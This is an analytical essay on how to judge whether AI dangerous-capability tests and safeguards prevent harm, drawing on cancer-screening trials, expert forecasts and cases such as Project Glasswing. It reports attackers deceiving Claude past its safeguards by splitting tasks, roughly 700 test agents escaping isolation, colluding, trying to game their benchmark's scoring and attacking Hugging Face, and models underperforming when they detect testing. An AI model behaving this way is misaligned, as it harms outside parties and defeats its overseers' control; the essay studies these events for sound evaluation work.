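Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers for violations. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes a single death, serious damage to property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports also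 go to officials, not to the public.

### What a cancer register has that AI records lack

The registers used in NordICC recorded cancers and deaths the same way for people invited to screening and people who were not, so even an incomplete register allows a fair comparison. If a register missed one cancer in ten in both groups, both risks would look lower than they were, but the ratio between them would hardly change.

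AI misuse records have no such protection, because a company that restricts a model in response to a test result will probably also monitor it more closely. The restriction may reduce misuse while the monitoring uncovers more of what remains, so recorded misuse could rise, fall or stay level whether or not the restriction worked.

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran the RAND trial of hacking skills, recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Developers can see which accounts asked for help with an attack, while investigators can see which networks attackers broke into. Matching these records, for example by date or by a distinctive piece of malicious code, could show how often a request for help led to an intrusion.

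Such a database would be a large improvement, but it would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. It also could not show how many of the matched attackers would have succeeded without AI. And companies would have to share user and victim information that they have legal and commercial reasons to keep private.

Without a register of this kind, the best available evidence comes from following individual alarms to see what happened next.

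### GPT-2: a delayed release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company withheld the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

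The alarm clearly changed OpenAI's decision, but the safeguard did not stop others from building a similar model. In August 2019, two computer science graduates of Brown University released one of about the same size, which they had built by following OpenAI's published work. From then on, anyone could download a full-sized model.

The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, by giving researchers time to study the smaller versions and build tools to detect machine-written text, or that GPT-2 was never good enough to do much harm. The Brown replica makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, since three months of access to a similar model led to no obvious wave of abuse. But misuse may have gone unnoticed, because readers usually can't tell which program wrote a piece of text. If OpenAI was wrong, it may have been mainly about timing, since criminals now use much better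 models for scams and fraud.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards as a precaution

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included filters that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold requiring these measures. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

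According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. A doctor might similarly treat a patient because a scan was unclear, without having found a tumour.

No biological attack involving Opus 4 has become public. This is very weak evidence that the safeguards worked or that the model was harmless, because such attacks were extremely rare before it existed. Suppose that, without safeguards, Opus 4 would have led to one successful attack every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing no attack in the 18 months after its release would still have been 97%. If the safeguards stopped every attack, or if the model was never dangerous, the chance would have been 100%. Seeing no attack therefore raises the odds of either possibility by only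 about 3%, relative to a dangerous model with useless safeguards. It doesn't help show whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless.

Anthropic could learn more from the attempts its filters block, but only about people who tried to use its own model.

### Claude Mythos Preview: how accurate was the alarm?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. About 50 partners that build or maintain important software received access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers had equally capable models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to about 150 more organisations.

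Independent testing supports the claim that the model was unusually capable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and places the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack.

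Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new flaws less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were also spending much more on searching. They might have found many of the flaws using older models with the same budget.

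The software library curl is a better comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. This result may understate the model's ability, since a heavily audited library has few flaws left.

### From flaws found to flaws fixed

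Project Glasswing was meant to prevent harm by getting flaws fixed, so the number of fixes is closer to the outcome than the number of discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes both the partners' work on their own software and Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures for serious flaws in the open-source scan on 22 May:

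| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, whatever their severity | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them.)

The positive predictive value was high, with about 91% of the checked findings real and 62% both real and serious. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw still remained, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

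The backlog had still not cleared by 2 November, when the public ledger for the open-source scan had 37,966 findings of all severities and only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. Another 1,670 findings were duplicates. If other people had already found those flaws, Mythos Preview added little by finding them too, much as many of the cancers that Galleri detected would have been found anyway.

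The ledger's count of 217 fixes is probably too low. VulnCheck, a security company that has been openly sceptical of the project, counted 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, about twice as many. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally and in large batches. The ledger covers open-source projects, whereas companies can repair their own software without waiting for volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

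In October Anthropic reported a much larger total for the partners, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as expecting the true figure to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. The total counts discoveries, so it can't show how many of the flaws were repaired.

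False alarms have also become more of a burden for some maintainers. In October, Anthropic introduced a new scanner that leaves more of the checking to them. Of 34 published reports about curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity, and had not yet assessed nine. In Anthropic's ledger, the true-positive rate is 94.2%. The curl results are worse partly because the reports lacked the human check, and partly because flaws in curl are rare, which lowers the share of alarms that are true.

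This is like a screening programme buying more scanners without hiring surgeons. It may be worse in one respect, because attackers can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

### From flaws fixed to attacks prevented

By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the project's warnings were exaggerated. At the general ratio of 1.4%, the expected number is about six. But many of the 442 were recent, and attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. In a wider count from Garrity's mid-year analysis, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, almost the same as the general ratio.

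These figures are weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos Preview would have been in attackers' hands. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw first, attackers can use it only against people who haven't updated. We would therefore expect a low exploitation rate among those flaws if the programme succeeded, but also if the flaws had never interested attackers.

The overall figures for early 2026 are also inconclusive. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may be acting faster, or the surge in new flaws may have made the exploited ones younger on average.

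Sceptics compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as high on several benchmarks and whose launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those benchmark comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, not seven. Even if the models had been equal, one uneventful launch would be a poor substitute for a comparison group, because OpenAI's customers, safeguards and timing were different.

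So the absence of a catastrophe has at least three possible explanations. Restricting the model may have kept a dangerous tool from attackers, the repairs may have removed their best opportunities, or the tool may have been less useful to them than Anthropic feared. Anthropic describes one case in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That is a benefit of using the model for defence, and doesn't show that restricting it prevented attacks.

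Anthropic has since relied more on filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while vetted professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. In a test of 50 simulated attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the filters for ordinary users blocked every task on the first prompt, and those for users approved for defensive work blocked 46. Users approved to simulate attacks had none blocked, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. For this group, protection depends entirely on how well Anthropic vets users.

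### Harm after a reassuring test

Harm can also follow a clean test result, which is the reverse of a needless alarm. A possible example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It banned the group's accounts and notified the organisations affected.

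The campaign did real harm, but it is not a clear case of a false negative. Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the model had not passed a test that was supposed to exclude this danger. The attackers also had to deceive Claude by dividing the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company, so the safeguards failed as much as the evaluation did.

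It is also unclear how much Claude contributed to the attacks. A state-sponsored group has skilled hackers and might have attacked the same targets without AI, perhaps more slowly. Claude's output sometimes listed passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers. Without a similar group that had no access to Claude to compare against, nobody can say how many of the break-ins were due to the model.

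The campaign shows the danger of applying a reassuring result to people the study did not cover. The RAND trial began in the same month that Anthropic detected the attacks. It found little clear benefit for novices and technically skilled people, but it was not designed to measure what a professional team could do.

Monitoring after release caught this campaign because the attackers used a model that Anthropic hosts. If they had used an open-weight model, the victims might have discovered the break-ins without learning that AI was involved, and the missed danger would not appear in any developer's records.

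### When the test does the harm

Screening trials weigh the benefits of a test against the injuries it causes. In NordICC, about 13 in every 10,000 people who had a colonoscopy had major bleeding. AI evaluations can injure people too, as OpenAI's test in July 2026 showed.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark in which they try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored their work. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

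People first believed that only one or two agents were involved in the incident, but the number was roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigation that corrected this was unusually open but limited. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They focused on one week in July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say any important removals are noted in the text. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

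The AI case differs from colonoscopy in two ways that make it more worrying. The patient who bears the risk of a colonoscopy has agreed to the procedure, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Complications in different patients are also largely independent, but the agents recruited one another. Of 533 agents active on their shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. An average risk per agent, calculated from earlier tests in which the agents could not communicate, would have badly underestimated the danger.

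California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. A court can decide whether OpenAI took enough care, but that is a separate question from whether this kind of testing does more good than harm, which depends on attacks the testing may have prevented.

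The test may also have had a benefit that is hard to count. It showed that agents could organise an attack together, which OpenAI might otherwise have learned only after giving similar agents to customers. If OpenAI now improves its containment and no further attacks follow, the improvements may be the reason. But the July attack arose from impossible tasks and an unplanned means of communication, a combination that might not have occurred again anyway.

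Outsiders would need a complication rate to compare testing methods, and that requires a sensible denominator. When Anthropic searched its own records, as described earlier, the rate was one break-in for every 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one for every 120 million in the widest, mostly because the widest search added hundreds of millions of transcripts and only one more break-in. Hospitals avoid this problem by counting colonoscopies, not every appointment. AI developers could similarly report how many test runs gave a model both an attack task and a possible route to the internet, and how many of those runs harmed someone outside.

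## Expert forecasts where the harm is too rare to count

Better records would help most with cyberattacks, because there are many of them to count. By contrast, experts put the yearly risk of people causing an epidemic that kills 100,000, by accident or on purpose, at only about 0.3%. If they are right, there is about a three in four chance that a century would pass without one. No trial or register can show whether AI evaluations lower a risk that small, so researchers ask experts to estimate it instead.

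### The trial nobody can run

Imagine a trial that randomises whole worlds. In half of them, developers test their models and act on the results, and the yearly risk is 0.15%. In the other half they don't, and it is 0.3%. One world followed for one year is a world-year. The number of world-years needed in each group is

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks, 1.960 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The steps are:

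- (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85
- 0.003 × 0.997 + 0.0015 × 0.9985 = 0.00449
- (0.003 − 0.0015)² = 0.00000225
- *n* = 7.85 × 0.00449 ÷ 0.00000225, or about 15,700

Over that time the two groups together would have about 70 epidemics. Counting countries instead of worlds would not help. Two hundred countries would provide 200 country-years of data each year, but each country has only a small fraction of the world's risk, so the trial would still have to wait for about 70 epidemics. Epidemics and AI models also cross borders.

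### What 20 quiet years rule out

With only one world to observe, the evidence that accumulates is a run of years in which nothing happens. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, just as for a clean run of *n* independent prompts. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 years, the upper limit is 1 − 0.861, or about 14% a year, so 20 quiet years can't rule out a risk more than 40 times as high as the experts' estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives a shortcut for samples above 30, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/*n*. By this shortcut, it takes 1,000 quiet years to rule out a yearly risk above 0.3%. Accepting 80% confidence instead of 95% lowers the 20-year limit only to 7.7%.

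The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for 20 years, which is hard to believe while AI models keep improving. And it assumes that investigators can tell which epidemics people caused. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the "Russian flu" of 1977 as only a potential accidental release, almost 50 years later.

### From a laboratory result to an outbreak, by judgement

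*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a method from nuclear safety, because nobody has a formula that turns a capability score into a risk. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a better starting point, the Active Site trial of novices doing laboratory work. Before the results were known, it surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. It also asked them to forecast the risk given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

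| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, 5% of the internet-only group succeed. AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but the forecast risk only slightly more than doubles. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 points of risk, and extrapolating to zero success gives a risk of 0.2%. The forecasters apparently thought that most of the present danger had little to do with novices using AI, which makes sense because the question included accidental leaks from laboratories.

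The table estimates an outcome from a surrogate endpoint, as the meta-analysis of 57 screening trials tried to do with late-stage cancer. But those trials had counted deaths, while the right-hand column of this table contains only opinions. The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold.

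### How good was the judgement?

One link in the forecasters' reasoning could be checked, the step from giving novices AI to their success in the laboratory.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

(The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The ratios in the forecast rows compare medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals expected.)

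The median forecast for the AI group was five times too high. Chance can't explain this, even in a small trial, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. But the 12% forecast for the internet group was within the range chance allows. So the forecasters were wrong mainly about what AI would add, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to reveal.

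The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, even though virologists know the work. The virologists expected too much of everyone, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But they also expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, which was closer to the truth than the doubling that the superforecasters expected.

I would not build much on the ranking in any case, and neither does the institute.

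None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled its data, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that the order was luck. All the groups were also predicting the same single trial.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The median forecast of success with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

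The forecasters' opinions were also much closer together than before, which the institute describes as greater consensus. This consensus warrants some caution, because the forecasters had converged around a trial with only nine successes.

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI models themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts had given 24.6%. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had no clear relationship with their views on long-term catastrophe, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose estimate of a rare disaster to trust. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

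### What experts think safeguards are worth

The closest thing to an estimate of what acting on an alarm achieves comes from an earlier survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked them for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how it would change if AI reached certain capabilities. These were the experts' medians:

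| Scenario | Yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

If the last two figures are right, the safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. That cuts the total risk by 68%, which would be *e* in the earlier formula for harm averted, and the increase due to AI by nearly 90%. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that is at least 850 expected deaths averted each year.

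Much of that benefit may not come from evaluations. In the scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, frontier models were closed and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies made companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. A government could require that screening without testing any AI models. A developer that raises an alarm also can't close other developers' models, so the forecast assumes a much stronger response than most alarms would produce.

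Such a forecast also may not measure the effect of a safeguard. Governments might adopt strict rules only after a narrowly averted attack, so a world with the rules would also be more dangerous. An expert who takes this into account will give that world a higher risk, even if they believe the rules work. Researchers have to ask explicitly what would happen if someone imposed the safeguards and everything else stayed the same.

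Most participants expected AI to reach the level in the table's second row only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet the 77 forecasters in the later Active Site survey still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels were different and some people may not have known about o3, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. They do suggest that experts found the test score more alarming when it was hypothetical than after a model had reached it.

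Righetti, who also worked on that survey, tried to make the reasoning easier to inspect by building a model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic and the likely deaths. In the model, if AI gave an extra 10% of science graduates the ability to make influenza virus and also helped with planning, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

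Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. But the model lets readers see which assumptions produce the higher figure. For example, Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of less-trained people who attempt an attack. By a rough calculation, removing that assumption cuts the 1.0% almost in half. No laboratory trial of uplift could test the assumption, because it concerns what people want to do.

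### Surveys from 2026

Newer surveys cover a wider range of dangers, and at first sight they disagree wildly.

| Forecasters | Event | Median or mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 21.5% within five years (mean) |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 (median) |
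| Same panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 (median) |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 (median) |

The first row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used three rounds in which experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Part of the gap comes from the low financial threshold, which a large cyberattack could reach without killing anyone. The method of averaging also matters. If 90 people say 0.3% and ten say 50%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

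They also asked about a future with pragmatic mitigations. The number of risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 of 24 to five, and dangerous capabilities were among the five. These experts evidently expected safeguards to help but were less optimistic than the biologists, who thought strong measures would bring the epidemic risk almost back to baseline.

The mid-2026 panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which also includes a forecast of losses from cyber-enabled crime that can be checked fairly soon. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, but each year's figure can be compared with the forecast.

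The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard of the AI models' forecasts. The institute asks the models how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than expected. When each model was told to assume a high score on a general capability index six months ahead, its forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. This too is a judgement that links a test score to harm, but it is much easier to obtain.

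The low cost of AI forecasts matters because few people understand both AI development and the fields where the harm would occur, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But that benchmark uses questions whose answers can be checked, and nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe. The models may also have learned from the same published surveys, so their agreement with human experts would be weak confirmation.

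### Choosing with forecasts, and checking them

A developer deciding today whether to restrict a model can't wait 1,000 years, and forecasts are a reasonable basis for the decision. Forecasting requires people to state what they assume about attackers, safeguards and the spread of models. It can also show which research would be most useful. If two experts agree about uplift but differ tenfold on how many people would attempt an attack, another laboratory trial won't resolve the disagreement. Asking for forecasts before a trial, as the institute did, also makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

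Forecasts can't confirm that a safeguard prevented harm. Suppose governments adopt the measures in the 2025 survey and experts then lower their estimate of the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The new estimate would rest on their earlier belief that the measures would work, without any new evidence. It would also take a long time to find out whether they were right. The chance of twenty years without an epidemic would be 92% if the measures worked that well and 78% if they did nothing, so twenty such years would raise the odds that the measures worked by less than a fifth. Raising those odds twentyfold would take about 350 years without an epidemic.

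## Where the comparison with screening fails, and which studies remain possible

AI models and attackers differ from patients and tumours in ways that make screening trials hard to copy. Most of these differences make it harder for developers to collect evidence that their testing prevents harm, but don't remove the need for it. A few make that evidence more necessary.

### Few models, many possible victims

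NordICC compared more than 84,000 people, but only a small number of AI models are at the frontier at any time, and they are related. Companies often develop new models from old ones, and Bengio and colleagues report that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Related subjects provide less information than independent ones. If the results of *n* models have a correlation of *ρ*, the models are worth about

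*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9.

A trial that randomises models is therefore unworkable, but researchers can randomise user accounts, organisations or software projects. In cancer screening, doctors test the same person they hope to protect, whereas AI evaluators test a model to protect hospitals, companies and the public, which gives researchers many more subjects to study. Testing donated blood is a closer parallel, because a blood bank tests each donation to protect whoever receives it.

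### Safeguards that move the harm elsewhere

Researchers can create the control group that a general release doesn't provide, but the two groups may affect each other. Suppose attackers would break into 200 of 2,000 hospitals in a year, and a safeguard protects a random half of the hospitals. It stops half of the break-ins there, but each attacker it stops goes on to break into an unprotected hospital. The protected half then has 50 break-ins and the other half 150. Comparing the two halves would suggest that the safeguard reduced break-ins by two-thirds, although the total number of break-ins is still 200.

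*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match the way effects spread. For example, researchers could protect 20% of hospitals in some regions and 80% in others. If unprotected hospitals have more break-ins where most of their neighbours are protected, attackers are probably moving from protected hospitals to unprotected ones. This design works less well when attackers can reach any hospital in the world.

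Another company's release can also make a safeguard ineffective. If an equally capable model is free to download, a trial of one developer's filters may correctly find that they have almost no effect on attacks. The developer could not have learned this from its own test scores.

### Attackers and models that respond to testing

A safeguard's effect can fade as attackers learn which requests a filter blocks and look for others, whereas tumours don't change their behaviour when doctors publish a trial. Suppose a filter at first prevents 40% of attacks, and its effect halves every three months. A one-month trial would find a reduction of about 36%, but the average over a year would be only 14%. Developers would have to keep measuring, for example by always leaving a small random group of accounts on the previous filter.

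Attackers may also be better than evaluators at getting a model to do dangerous things. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of flaws of a certain type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A model can therefore do at least what it does in a test, and may be able to do more.

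A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Nothing in cancer screening resembles this. Such underperformance could make a test least sensitive for the most capable models, so evaluators might find fewer dangerous capabilities even as the danger increased.

This makes outcome evidence more valuable, because a count of real break-ins doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. But a model that behaved well in ordinary use might still behave differently in a rare situation with much more at stake, and a low count of everyday incidents would not rule that out.

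### Who runs the test and who bears the harm

An AI developer often designs the test, decides how much effort to put into it, interprets the result and chooses the safeguard. Other people suffer most of the harm if it chooses badly. Suppose a restriction would cost a company $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear 5%. The restriction is worthwhile for society, but the company would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it has a reason to read an unclear result as reassuring. A company that delays a release may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. Sometimes a company may gain from raising an alarm, because by warning that its model is dangerously capable, it also advertises the model's capability.

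Medicine has conflicts of interest too: GRAIL paid for the trial of its own cancer test. But the trial had a control group and a main outcome that the investigators had chosen in advance, so GRAIL could not present the extra cancers found as proof of success when late-stage cancers had not fallen. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking an AI developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

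Before starting work, outside researchers can negotiate a contract that gives them the right to publish. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended such contracts, but a team that depends on a company for access may be unable to insist on one. The conflict of interest is a reason to ask for outcome evidence, preferably from records that the developer doesn't keep. A company can change how many dangerous capabilities it finds by changing how hard it looks, but it has much less influence over how many hospitals report a break-in.

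### Models that last for months

The NordICC investigators have followed the same people for more than a decade, but an AI model may be out of date before a trial has finished recruiting. The first *International AI Safety Report* needed an update within its first year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field is moving too fast for a single yearly report.

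Speed matters less if researchers test a procedure that outlasts any single model. A hospital trial can compare two ways of deciding who needs surgery even if the surgeons' instruments improve during the trial. Likewise, a developer could compare two rules for vetting users, applying both to each new model as it comes out. The result would describe the average effect of the rules over that period. It would still apply after the first model was replaced, but could become outdated if a much more capable model changed what attackers wanted.

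Cyberattacks also produce outcomes faster than cancer does. Attackers exploit some software flaws within a month of their disclosure, whereas a growth in the bowel can take more than ten years to kill someone.

### Parachutes, bridges and catastrophes

Even if trials are possible, waiting for deaths before acting on an alarm about a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the alarm. If a test suggests that a model could help someone start an epidemic, no responsible government would withhold safeguards from half of the world to measure the safeguards' effect. We also accept many safety measures without trials. For example, engineers check that a bridge is safe by calculating the loads on it and testing its materials.

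Smith and Pell (2003) made this argument as a joke in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They pointed out that some people have survived falls without a parachute, and that people who jump without one may differ from other jumpers in their mental health and income. Their two options were to accept that common sense may sometimes be enough, or to ban parachutes outside a proper trial, in which anyone who insisted on the ban could volunteer to take part.

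The joke works because a parachute has a huge and immediate effect, and everyone knows what usually happens without one. Randomised trials are most useful when effects are modest, but medicine has a few cases like the parachute. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for a type of rectal cancer. Every sign of the tumour disappeared in each of the first 12 patients. If a quarter of such patients did that well without the drug (an invented figure), the chance of 12 in a row would be about one in 17 million.

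Doctors often think a practice works as obviously as a parachute when it has only a modest effect or none. Researchers later followed up 35 medical practices that articles citing Smith and Pell had likened to parachutes. Researchers had planned, started or finished trials of 22 of them. Six of the 22 had a clear benefit, five did not work and five had mixed results. The trials of two others had been halted, and those of the remaining four were unfinished. Smith and Pell mention hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women from heart disease until randomised trials found that it increased the risk. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 established practices that trials contradicted.

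Some AI safeguards, such as repairing a known flaw in a web browser, are almost like parachutes, whose benefit is clear without a trial. The benefit of restricting access to a model is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened otherwise, and attackers can look for a way round the restriction or use something else.

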